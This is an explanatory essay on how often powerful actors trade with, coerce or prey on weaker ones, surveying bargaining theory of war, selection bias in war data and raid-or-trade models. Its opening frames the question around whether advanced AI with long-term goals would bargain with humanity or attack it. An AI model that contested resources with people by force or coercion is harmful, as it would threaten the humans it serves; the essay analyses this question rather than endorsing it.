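# How often powerful actors trade, settle or prey on weaker ones, and whether those rates apply to advanced AI

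## What would count as evidence that powerful actors cooperate or prey on others?

States often quarrel but seldom go to war. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that powerful agents with different goals usually compromise, so advanced AI would be more likely to bargain with people than to attack them. Advanced AI here means systems that pursue long-term goals and have enough power to contest resources with states or humanity.

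The economist Garett Jones, whose posts prompted the essay *AGI and War*, argued that very powerful actors already live alongside very weak ones and mostly trade with them, and asked why still more powerful actors would behave differently. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies theories of why states fight to AI and finds reasons to expect bargaining to fail. The paper is partly a response to an online exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai. Both arguments rest on a factual premise about how the strong have treated the weak. Testing that premise means deciding which cases to count and what to call peace.

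A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao, 2026) draws a comparison with medicine, where a doctor with a pale patient should first ask how often patients of similar age, blood pressure and history suffer the feared event. Similarly, if a share x of the cases in reference class F ended in war, and a new case belongs to F, then x is a first estimate of the chance of war in the new case, before anyone considers its details.

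Every case belongs to many classes, and the share differs from one class to the next. Two states that quarrel over a port can be classed as a pair of countries, as neighbours, as parties to a territorial dispute and perhaps as states of very unequal strength. The arithmetic doesn't determine which class to use. Rao thinks the most obvious class, all pairs of countries, is almost useless for judging a live dispute, because it consists mostly of pairs like Indonesia and Bolivia, which have nothing to fight about. The same objection applies to citing the general rarity of war to show that a strong party with a reason to take something will hold back.

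### Four ways to get a port

Defining the outcome needs as much care as defining the reference class. Suppose a strong state wants a weaker neighbour's port. The port is worth 60 to the neighbour and 100 to the strong state, because the strong state has a fleet to keep there.

The strong state might buy it for 80, which leaves each side 20 better off. That is an exchange, a transfer that both sides prefer to having no dealings at all. The United States and Denmark agreed to a similar exchange in 1867. The Americans wanted the Danish West Indies, above all the harbour of St. Thomas. According to the historian Hans Christian Bjerg, the Danish cabinet was ready to negotiate, mainly for economic reasons. The treaty set a price of $7.5 million in gold and required a referendum on the islands, but only about 1,000 people could vote, so most islanders had no say in the exchange between the two governments.

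The strong state could instead send warships to the harbour mouth and offer 10. The neighbour would much rather keep a port worth 60, but it expects to lose the port and part of a city if it refuses, so it signs. This is a coerced settlement, an agreement reached without fighting that the weaker side accepts only because it expects worse from force.

A coerced sale can look much like a voluntary one on paper, as the Danish islands show. An 1867 treaty to sell them to the United States failed, and the United States tried again during the First World War. Danish leaders resisted until Secretary of State Robert Lansing hinted that the United States might seize the islands to keep Germany from getting them. Denmark then sold them for $25 million. The journalist Becky Little calls this a bullying tactic that worked. The St. Croix Landmarks Society adds that the islands had become a financial drain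 on Denmark, so the threat may not have been the only reason for the sale. A useful test is whether the weaker side would have signed if the stronger side had been unable to use force. Denmark fairly clearly would have signed in 1867 but probably not in 1917, though a historian could dispute the judgment about 1917.

A third possibility is that the strong state's troops occupy the port overnight, the outnumbered garrison does not shoot, and nobody signs anything. This is seizure without a fight, a tactic political scientists call a fait accompli. Russia's taking of Crimea in 2014 is the usual example. In a discussion for the Strategic Studies Institute's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, one speaker put Ukraine's loss at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty.

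Or the garrison does shoot, the neighbour's army joins in, and there is a war.

One real port, Memel (now Klaipėda), went through two of these outcomes, or nearly so, in sixteen years. In January 1923 Lithuania took it from a small French garrison in a staged revolt that killed about fifteen people, and the powers responsible for the territory accepted the result. In March 1939 Lithuania handed Memel over to Germany, which had threatened to invade and to bomb Kaunas, Lithuania's de facto capital, if it refused.

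Predation means gaining by taking or destroying what another holds, or by threatening to. A strong state that tries to get a weaker neighbour's port by force or the threat of force is preying on that neighbour. This is true whether the neighbour signs an agreement, stands aside or fights, though only fighting makes it a war.

### Why a count of wars misses most predation

The standard list of wars comes from the Correlates of War Project. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Only the deaths of armed personnel count towards the threshold. A massacre of disarmed prisoners does not qualify, because both sides must be fighting. These rules are sensible for studying combat, but they leave out forms of predation such as purchases under threat, overnight troop landings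 and the slaughter of people who could not fight back.

The rules can also exclude very unequal wars. For wars between a state and an opponent outside the system of recognised states, which include colonial conquests, Singer and Small originally counted only the state's own dead, partly because the other side's losses "often went uncounted or unrecorded". Under that rule, a conflict in which the state lost 300 soldiers and killed 5,000 opponents would not have counted as a war. The project decided in 1997 to count the dead on both sides, and Sarkees reports that the number of such wars on record rose significantly.

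Counting only wars as predation would miss cases like Haiti's settlement with France. Haiti had won its independence in 1804. In 1825 it "agreed", as Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues (2022) put it, to pay France 150 million francs and give French imports preferential treatment. It did so under the threat of a naval blockade, according to the Haitian history site Island Luminous. The BnF's *Haiti's independence debt* estimates that the sum was at least ten times Haiti's annual revenue. Haiti had to borrow 30 million francs on the French market to pay the first instalment.

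Baron, Havercroft and colleagues note that the canonical texts of international relations define peace as the absence of violence, although the Latin *pax* comes from a verb for making a pact, which could end in submission as well as friendship. In *The Peace Scale*, Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2008) complained that researchers on war often treat peace as an afterthought, and built a five-level scale of peace between pairs of states. A finer scale helps, but anyone testing the inference about powerful agents also needs to know whether the weaker party had to give something up to be left in peace.

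Some researchers directly count how often states try to take territory. The political scientist Dan Altman collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for the book *Taking Territory*. Before 1945, as the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarizes, states attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war. Large conquests have become less common, so the change is partly a real decline in what states take. But a fall in the number of wars overstates that decline, because a list of wars leaves out small seizures that don't lead to war.

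Statistical studies of war usually count dyad-years, each of which is one pair of states observed for one year. With 190 states, there are 190 × 189 ÷ 2 = 17,955 observations per year, most of them uneventful, such as those for Indonesia and Bolivia. If a state pays tribute to a neighbour under threat for ten years, that adds ten observations of peace. In the dyadic dataset in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816*, two states are at war only if each suffers at least 100 battle-related deaths or commits at least 1,000 troops to battle against the other. A state too weak to meet either threshold therefore cannot appear in the dataset as having been attacked in a war, whatever it lost.

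*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 1990) defines a crisis as a dispute in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a serious threat, limited time to respond and a real chance of military hostilities. The ultimatum over Memel would fit this definition. Crises are a better class than all dyad-years for studying what happens after a strong state makes a demand, and they include many coerced settlements that a list of wars omits. They still leave out cases in which a weak state gives way before its leaders think fighting is likely.

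### Conduct and incentives

People who argue from the rarity of war often confuse how often actors fight with how often they would gain more by taking than by trading. Researchers can observe how often actors fight, at least roughly, but they have to infer how often taking would have been better, because nobody records what a state would have gained from an attack it did not make.

Suppose the strong state in the earlier example has five weaker neighbours, each with a port. Buying a port still brings it a gain of 20. Attacking costs it 40 and wins the port, worth 100, with probability p, so the expected gain is 100p − 40. This is more than the gain from buying when p is above 0.6. If the state's chances of winning against the five neighbours are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, attacking has the higher expected gain against two of them.

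Now suppose that those two neighbours know the odds. When the warships arrive, they hand over their ports for 10 each, and the other three sell at the full price. If attacking costs 80 instead of 40, even the best attack brings in only 10, so threats no longer work and all five neighbours sell at the full price. Neither case involves a war, so a low rate of war is consistent with both, even though the strong state had good reason to prey on two neighbours in the first case and did so, and had no such reason in the second.

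A seizure also does not prove that the state benefited from it. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) examined why states since 1945 have seized, and even fought wars over, remarkably small areas. The material or ethnic value of the land largely failed to explain it. They argue that actors more often take territory to be seen taking it, often because of the career incentives of military officers. If so, some seizures helped an officer's career but were bad for the state, and an observer who inferred the state's interests from its behaviour would get them wrong.

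Researchers can use formal methods to infer payoffs from choices. Signorino and Tarar (2006) modelled attempts to deter an attack as a game between the two sides, defined each side's payoffs in terms of measurable variables such as the balance of forces, and estimated the model on cases that earlier researchers had collected. They found that the probability of war did not rise or fall steadily with many of these variables, although the usual statistical models assume that it does. This approach improves on counting outcomes, but its estimates of what states stood to gain still depend on how well the chosen game represents the situation.

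### Which targets get attacked

Strong actors also tend to attack where they expect to gain, so the returns from past attacks do not show what a strong actor would have gained by attacking the average target. Take the five neighbours again, with the cost of attacking again set at 40, and suppose this time that the two easy targets refuse to yield. The strong state attacks them, with expected gains of 50 and 40, an average of 45. A historian who studied only these attacks would conclude that war brings more than twice the gain of trade. Yet across all five neighbours, the average gain from attacking would have been 8, compared with 20 from buying.

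The bias can also run the other way. If easy targets surrender at the first threat, they don't appear in the record of wars, which leaves only attacks on opponents who thought they had a chance. The record then makes force look less worthwhile than it was. Which bias is larger depends on how often the weak give in, and a list of wars doesn't include that.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead careful people. It examines a dispute over cases in which one state threatens another and a third state then warns that it will defend the target. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 58 such crises and judged that the warning had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only 10 as genuine and found at most two successes. Both pairs defined success the same way, and each blamed the gap on how the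 other had applied the definition.

Fearon's explanation is that would-be attackers consider a state's allies before they start a crisis. Suppose everyone expects an ally of the weak state with the port to fight. Most would-be attackers stay away, so there is no crisis to study. Only a state that wants the port badly enough to risk war with the ally will make a threat, and such a state is unlikely to back down when the ally warns it. Among recorded crises, then, the most believable warnings should fail most often, even if believable commitments prevent many crises from starting. Lebow and Stein had excluded many cases because the warnings in them were not very credible. On Fearon's account, that left them with the most determined challengers, so they should have expected a low success rate.

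Fearon points out that selection bias arises whenever the factors that lead people into a case also affect how it turns out, which is true of revolutions and wars as well as threats. Signorino (2002) argues that scholars of international relations cannot protect themselves from this bias by claiming that a finding holds only for the cases in the sample. Someone who applies historical rates to advanced AI could not use that defence anyway, because they are making a claim about an actor outside the sample.

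## Why do actors fight when a settlement would cost both less?

In the port example, the two neighbours that expected to lose handed over their ports without a battle, which spared both sides the losses of fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why the same reasoning doesn't prevent every war. Both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. If both have a fair idea of how a war would end, they could agree on that result beforehand and keep what the war would have destroyed.

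When a deal was available that both sides would have preferred to fighting, an explanation of the war has to include what kept them from making it. Several familiar explanations leave this out. A state may attack because it expects to gain more than it loses and because no world government exists to stop it, but both can be true when such a deal is available. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. Goldstein's argument about AI also starts from this view.

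### The settlement range

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of it. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting, so it will accept any share at least that large. B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If A's share is x, B keeps 1 − x, so B accepts as long as

1 − x ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d), or equivalently x ≤ p(1 − d) + d.

The settlement range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d for A's share. At each end, one side is indifferent. The range has width d, the share of the prize that war would destroy. If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), each side expects 0.4 from fighting, and both do better with any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

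If A becomes stronger, the range shifts but stays just as wide. When A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, for example, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92. In this theory, as Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

Fearon's own version gives each side a separate cost of war, measured against the value of what they are fighting over. Even a war that would kill few people can have a high cost in this sense if there is little to win. Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. He compares a leader who does to a compulsive gambler and gives Hitler as a possible example. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that even such leaders would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, because a lottery destroys nothing.

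Two sides that know a settlement would leave them both better off will go to war only if something prevents them from settling. Fearon considered three such obstacles: the sides may have private information and reasons to bluff, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

### Private information and bluffing

Two sides can reliably settle within the range only if they know roughly where it is. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) gives an example in which A is either strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning, or weak, with a 1/4 chance. A knows which, but B thinks the two are equally likely.

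Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A strong A won't take less than 0.6, while a weak A would settle for 0.2. If B offers 0.6, both types accept and B keeps 0.4. If B offers 0.2, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.8, but a strong A fights and B's expected share is 0.2. The two types are equally likely, so the low offer gives B an average of 0.5. B does better with the low offer, even though it brings a 50% risk of war.

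With these odds, B does better to gamble if war would destroy less than a third of the prize, and to concede enough to avoid war if it would destroy more. War is more likely here when it would be less destructive, because B then risks less by testing whether the other side is bluffing.

B can't rely on A's claim to be strong, because a weak A would say the same thing. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to well over 100%, so at least one side was too optimistic. The Tsar's government refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria during 1903, largely because it believed Japan wouldn't dare to attack.

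Japan knew more than Russia about the two sides' military strength. Its intelligence service clearly understood Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. Most historians who have studied the case think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan of attack to support them, it would have helped Russia defeat the attack.

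States can make their claims more believable by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a bluffer, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. Jackson and Morelli explain military parades and public nuclear tests this way. Such signals can also be dangerous. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning did not convince Berlin, because Russia could have said the same if it were bluffing. Mobilisation was more convincing, but by then backing down had become much harder. Fearon concludes that a rational state may run a real risk of war to show that it would fight.

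Better diplomatic procedures can't entirely remove the risk of fighting. Fey and Ramsay studied every form of crisis bargaining in which either side can resort to force on its own, and found that none eliminates that risk under the most general kind of uncertainty about the value of war.

Private information explains some other wars poorly. A few years of combat should teach each side what it didn't know about the other, yet Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell also points to Britain, which went to war in 1939 as it became more confident about what Hitler wanted. When British leaders were unsure of his aims, they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. By that summer they were much more certain, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's aims in the east, "I don't see any way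 of accommodating him."

### Deals that one side would later break

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Jackson and Morelli say this is probably the most common reason for failed bargaining, and cite the Munich Agreement of 1938, which Hitler broke by taking the rest of Czechoslovakia.

A power shift, a change over time in each side's chance of winning a fight, can lead to war even if neither side acts in bad faith. The declining side may start a preventive war so that it doesn't have to fight or bargain later from a weaker position.

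Suppose that the prize yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and that both sides value the two years equally. A war this year decides who gets both and destroys a fraction d of each. The declining side would win with probability p1 this year but only p2 next year. Fighting now gives it an expected 2p1(1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. Next year the rival will leave it no more than it could get by fighting then, which is p2(1 − d). The declining side therefore fights now if

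2p1(1 − d) > 1 + p2(1 − d).

Suppose d is 0.1 and the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.1. War is worth 1.44 to that side, and the best peace it can count on is worth 1.09, so it attacks. In Powell's version of the model, the declining side makes next year's offer and so keeps what is saved by not fighting. That raises the value of peace to 1.19, which is still less than the value of war.

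Both sides would do better than by fighting if the declining side received three quarters of the prize each year. It would get 1.5 in total, and the rising side would get 0.5 instead of the 0.36 it can expect from war. But the declining side knows that next year the rising side will be strong enough to insist on 0.91 of that year's prize. The rising side would willingly promise now not to do this, but it has no way to make the promise believable.

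A smaller shift in power need not cause war. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4, it gets 1.08 from war and up to 1.36 from peace.

This result depends heavily on how long the sides expect the new balance of power to last. If the prize lasts four years instead of two, and the declining side's chance of winning is 0.4 from the second year on, war now gives that side 4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.16, while the best peace gives it 1 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.08. The shift that was harmless over two years now leads to war, because one year of generous concessions can't make up for three years of weakness. For very patient sides and an indefinite future, Powell shows that war follows if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, exceeds d, where d is the share of the prize that war destroys. When war destroys a tenth of the prize, a sudden fall of a little over 11 percentage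 points is enough.

The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. If power shifts slowly, the sides can adjust the division a little at a time, and the declining side never loses enough at once to make war the better option. A rising side can also try to avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

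Germany in 1914 is the usual historical case. German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could press harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but everyone could see that once it was stronger, Austria would have to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. He doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but it made them more willing to risk war.

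Concessions can shift power, so a state may refuse a demand it would otherwise accept if giving in would make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because its leaders thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each side then needs at least 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and those two shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars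 by itself. The great powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, so the advantage of attacking first can't have been overwhelming. But a first-strike advantage also narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, which leaves less room for error in bargaining. Powell shows that preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic land share the same mechanism, a large, rapid shift in power that today's deal cannot make up for.

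Powell adds a different problem, the cost of keeping a peace that depends on deterrence. The model so far treats arms as free. If one side must spend heavily every year to deter the other, a war that might remove the threat for good can look preferable. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. He was worried about the expense, though he seems to have believed that deterrence would work.

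### Prizes that nobody can divide

Some prizes seem impossible to share. The immediate dispute behind the 1870 war between France and Prussia was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne can't usefully be divided. If either A or B must get everything, both outcomes may fall outside the settlement range.

Fearon accepts that states could in principle fight because they can't divide what they both want, but he doubts that this explains many wars. States can pay each other or trade concessions on different issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. People can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Two princes could in theory have alternated on the Spanish throne. Nobody seems to have suggested it,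 because it would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended it at home. Fearon argues that politics, not the nature of the throne, prevented them from sharing it.

Powell argues that a dispute over an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem. Suppose that two evenly matched sides want something they cannot split, and that war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each expects 0.4 of the original value from fighting. If they toss a coin for it instead, each expects 0.5, because the odds are the same and nothing is destroyed. Both sides would therefore do better with the coin toss than with war, but the loser would still have an army and may refuse to hand over the prize.

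Other scholars think indivisibility matters more than this suggests, especially for holy places. Powell cites Hassner, who argues that people often see sacred sites as indivisible, and Goddard, who argues that territory comes to seem indivisible because of how leaders justify their claims to it. Their work is compatible with Powell's argument, which shows only that indivisibility isn't a logically separate cause of war. Leaders may still fight for a holy city if they would lose power for settling the dispute with a coin toss.

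### Leaders who gain from war, and leaders who miscalculate

So far A and B have each been a single decision-maker who bears the losses from war, but the people who start wars often don't bear those losses. Fearon leaves these cases out of his analysis, though he says they are very important in practice.

A leader who ignores the costs of war can still settle. In the example with even odds and a loss of one fifth, a leader of A who cares nothing about the destruction insists on at least 0.5 of the prize. B will concede up to 0.6, so a deal is possible. To rule out a deal, the leader has to get something from war that a settlement wouldn't provide. Suppose victory would keep the leader in office, and the leader values this as much as another 0.3 of the prize. An even chance of winning adds 0.15, so the leader now demands 0.65, more than B will concede.

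Powell treats this as another failure of commitment, this time inside the country. The leader's domestic opponents would also be better off without the war, and they could promise the leader a generous share of power and money for keeping the peace, but the leader couldn't trust them to deliver it once they were in office. So the theory can account for self-interested leaders, but using it to predict peace then requires knowing how war would affect the leaders as well as their countries. Elections don't fully solve the problem, because voters may want an aggressive leader who can get better terms. Jackson and Morelli point out that choosing such a leader can be worth it to voters even if it raises the risk of war.

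The other common objection is that leaders are not rational. Jackson and Morelli use a loose definition of rationality, under which people choose what they expect will best serve their goals, whatever those goals are and however wrong their beliefs. Many religious wars fit the theory on that definition, including much of the fighting in the Crusades, where the Crusaders also fought one another over territory. A leader who claims only to carry out the will of a higher being does not fit, because nobody can bargain with such a person. Jackson and Morelli acknowledge that the definition could become so loose that it explains everything.

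Fearon defends assuming rationality as a benchmark because it is hard to say how much irrationality contributes to war without knowing what rational leaders would do. A rational leader who meets unexpected resistance should wonder whether the enemy is stronger than it looked. Fearon knew of no clear case in any international crisis of leaders reasoning that way about their chances of victory, although they often revised their view of the enemy's willingness to fight. This suggests that simple misjudgment of relative strength may be a more important cause of war than military secrets.

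### How wars caused by mistrust ever end

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if two states fight because neither can trust a deal, it is hard to explain why they would ever stop. Suppose a declining state attacks and cripples its rival. The attacker now has the advantage, so the rival has good reason to distrust its promises. If they settle anyway, Gartzke asks why they could not have foreseen the settlement and signed it before the war. He concludes that wars caused only by commitment problems should be rare and very destructive, lasting until one side cannot go on, and that most wars must involve uncertainty.

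*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) reports that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. In most wars, then, both sides agreed to stop while they could still have fought on. If mistrust started those wars, we also have to explain how the fighting resolved it.

In one model, fighting can itself make peace possible. Two sides fight a series of battles that use up their resources, and a surprise attack on an unprepared opponent has a good chance of finishing it off. The threat of a long war afterwards might deter such an attack, but both sides want peace as soon as possible, so neither can believably threaten to keep fighting for long. As battles destroy more, each side has less to gain from continuing the war, and in the model this makes the threats that deter an attack more believable. The sides can then make peace, though only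 at certain moments. By then, each may be worse off than if it had conceded the whole prize at the start.

This means the commitment explanation can still hold in principle, at least for wars that arise from the advantage of surprise. It doesn't show that the 67 wars ended this way. Many may have begun because of private information and stopped once the fighting showed who was stronger, which is a simpler explanation of a negotiated peace.

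### How well researchers have tested the theory

Gartzke and Poast, in *Empirically Assessing the Bargaining Theory of War* (2017), complain that scholars have adopted the theory for its compelling logic but have done little to test it systematically. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring the theory's main causes of war, which are beliefs and expectations. For example, it is hard to measure how uncertain a government was or to observe it revising its beliefs during a war.

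Uncertainty also makes wars hard to predict. If two governments could tell that their crisis would end in war, they would have reason to settle. Gartzke infers that crises which lead to war must look much like crises which don't, both to the governments and to outsiders. Researchers may become good at predicting which states will have a crisis, but predicting which crises will become wars may stay close to guesswork. If nobody can see the deciding factor in advance, the frequency of war among similar crises may be about the best available forecast. Large power shifts are easier to see coming, so that frequency alone is not enough when a forecaster expects one.

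The existing tests of bargaining theory give it mixed support. The theory suggests that peace should last longer after a civil war that ends in military victory, because the winner has nobody left to bargain against. Hartzell, in *Bargaining Theory, Civil War Outcomes, and War Recurrence*, reports that a growing number of studies cast doubt on this prediction, and questions how well a theory built for wars between states suits civil wars. Lake and Wan count it as a success that the theory can explain why democracies rarely fight each other. The explanation is that open political systems reveal more information. But researchers knew about this pattern before they had the explanation, so it is weaker evidence than a new prediction would be.

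Another approach is to build the bargaining model into the statistical model, as Signorino and Tarar did for deterrence. In *A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War*, Kenkel and Ramsay (2016) model one side making an offer and the other accepting it or going to war. They estimate military strength, the cost of fighting and uncertainty from observable features of states. The method assumes that states behave as the model describes, so it is better suited to estimating these quantities than to testing the theory.

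### Peace on unequal terms

Two sides should settle if they both know the odds and the likely losses, can trust each other to keep a deal, and have leaders who would gain nothing extra from war. The mathematics behind this claim is more secure than the evidence for it. Which division they settle on depends on how they bargain. In Fearon's simplest model, A makes a demand that B can only accept or fight over, so A asks for the most that B will concede and keeps the whole benefit of avoiding war. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, A takes 0.6 and B gets 0.4, which is what B would have expected from fighting.

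The model also takes no account of who owned the prize. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would get more by fighting than it has now. Suppose B owns the whole prize and A has no claim to it, but A would win a war with probability 0.9. A expects 0.72 of the prize from fighting and has none of it now, so A is dissatisfied and B must give up at least 0.72 to keep the peace. If A makes the demand, B keeps only 0.08, which is what it could expect from a war. That deal is at the edge of the settlement range, so B has no reason to fight, even though it loses 0.92 of a prize it would have kept if A had never appeared.

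## When does taking pay more than trading?

In the last example, A could get the prize only by fighting or threatening to fight. Often the stronger side could also buy what it wants. Suppose that something is worth V to the strong side, which would win it by force with probability q, and that seizing it destroys a share k of its value. Let F be the cost of the force, and L the future trade and reputation that the strong side loses by using it. Seizing then brings an expected

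qV(1 − k) − F − L,

while buying at a price P brings V − P.

If V is 100, P is 40, q is 0.9 and k is 0.2, seizing brings 72 before costs and buying brings 60, so seizing is better only if F + L is below 12. If the strong side earns 5 a year from other dealings with the owner, and seizing would end them for three years, L is 15 and buying is better even if the force costs nothing.

The power to seize also lowers the price. Suppose the owner would not freely sell for less than 40. Without force, the two sides could agree on any price from 40 to 100. But a buyer that could attack won't pay more than 100 minus what it would get by attacking. If F + L is 30, seizing would bring it 42, so it will pay at most 58. The owner can then expect a price between 40 and 58, which is still acceptable but far below the 100 that was possible without force.

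If F + L falls to 10, the buyer will pay at most 38, which is less than the owner would freely accept. But the owner can no longer keep the property without a fight. If it fights, it has a one in ten chance of keeping four fifths of a property it values at 40, which is worth 3.2 on average. Both sides would therefore do better with a sale at any price between 3.2 and 38 than with a fight, and such a sale would be a coerced settlement.

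In *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, Benson (2006) applies this reasoning to relations between Native American peoples, adapting a "raid or trade" model that Anderson and McChesney built for relations between Native Americans and whites. Horses spread slowly across the Plains, making buffalo territory more valuable to the groups that had them and fighting easier for the groups that got them first. The Apache, who were among the first, copied Spanish methods and rode to war protected by layers of buffalo leather. Benson uses changes like these to explain why the same peoples traded at some times and raided at others.

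Benson cites the massacre at Crow Creek in about 1325 against writers who explain Plains warfare by a culture that prized courage, some of whom have claimed that its aim was never to win land. Colder and drier weather had pushed farming villagers south into their neighbours' territory before the massacre, in which the attackers apparently killed about 500 people. Benson also argues that beliefs praising raiders spread because raiding was profitable. But the model predicts only the direction in which behaviour should change, and nobody measured the costs at the time, so it is fairly easy to fit to a history that is already known.

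### Producing and fighting

So far the cost of force has been a fixed number, but both sides choose how much to spend on fighting. Economists including Jack Hirshleifer, Stergios Skaperdas and Herschel Grossman built models of this choice. In Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, each of two sides divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common total, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it. In the usual version, if A puts a into fighting and B puts in b, A's share is

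aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ).

The number m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its opponent gets two thirds of the total if m is 1, and about 94% if m is 4.

Suppose that A starts with 60, B starts with 40 and m is 1. Each side does best, given what the other does, by putting 25 into fighting. That leaves 35 and 15 for production, so together they produce 50 and get 25 each. Both are worse off than if neither had fought, but B has caught up with A. Hirshleifer calls this the paradox of power. An extra unit of fighting is worth as much to the poorer side as to the richer one, so both put the same amount into fighting, which is a larger share of the poorer side's resources.

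Even a very weak side can do well in this model. If A starts with 90 and B with 10, B puts everything into fighting and A puts in about 22. B ends up with about 22, more than twice what it started with, and A ends up with 47.

The paradox fails when fighting is decisive enough. With the same starting resources and m equal to 4, B again puts all its resources into fighting, but it ends up with about 5 while A gets 66. A's advantage grows from 9:1 to about 14:1. Someone who expects weak parties to avoid falling further behind by fighting harder is therefore assuming that a large advantage in effort doesn't decide the outcome.

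The paradox may also fail between organised groups. *The paradox of power revisited* models groups whose members compete with one another but cooperate against outsiders. Less productive members have an advantage inside the group because they give up less output when they spend time on weapons. But in conflicts between groups, the more productive group has the advantage because it can mobilise resources more easily. This suggests the paradox is a poor guide to relations between rich and poor states.

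Hirshleifer's model also gives each side no way to protect what it produces except by fighting over the total. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) separate offensive weapons from fortifications and ask when nobody would arm to attack. In a simplified version, an owner with 100 units builds fortifications, and a raider then decides how much to spend on weapons. If the owner spends h and the raider spends z, the raider captures the fraction ez / (h + ez), where e measures how well weapons work against fortifications. A fifth of what the raider captures is destroyed.

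If e is 0.25, the owner can spend 20 on walls and keep the other 80 in peace, because even the first unit of weapons would then cost the raider more than it brings in. If e is 2, deterring the raider would take walls costing 160, more than the property is worth. The owner does best to spend about 16, and has about 16 left after paying for the walls and being raided. The raider gains about 38. The peace in the first case depends on the walls and would end if weapons improved enough.

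In experiments, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues had people divide their effort between production and taking, and varied what happened after a fight. When players met only once, letting losers destroy their resources could reduce the effort players put into taking. When the same players met repeatedly, that effort fell considerably, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. Those groups often stopped only after substantial early conflict, and had to send costly signals before the fighting ended.

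### Raiders who settle

An attacker that expects to return also has a reason to leave its victims something. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) compares "roving bandits", who loot and move on, with a "stationary bandit", who controls a territory and takes a regular share as tax. When many bandits compete to steal, people have little reason to produce. A bandit with a secure monopoly gains when its subjects produce more, so it has reason to limit how much it takes and to provide order.

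Suppose villagers harvest 100. A raider can take all of it, but the villagers will then stop planting. If the raider instead takes half of every harvest, the villagers plant less and harvest 50 a year, which gives the raider 25. Taxing for more than four years brings in more than looting once. If the raider might lose control of the village, taxing is better only if its chance of keeping control from one year to the next is above three quarters. A raider who taxes half of any extra harvest also gains from spending 1 on guards or a road if that adds more than 2 to the harvest.

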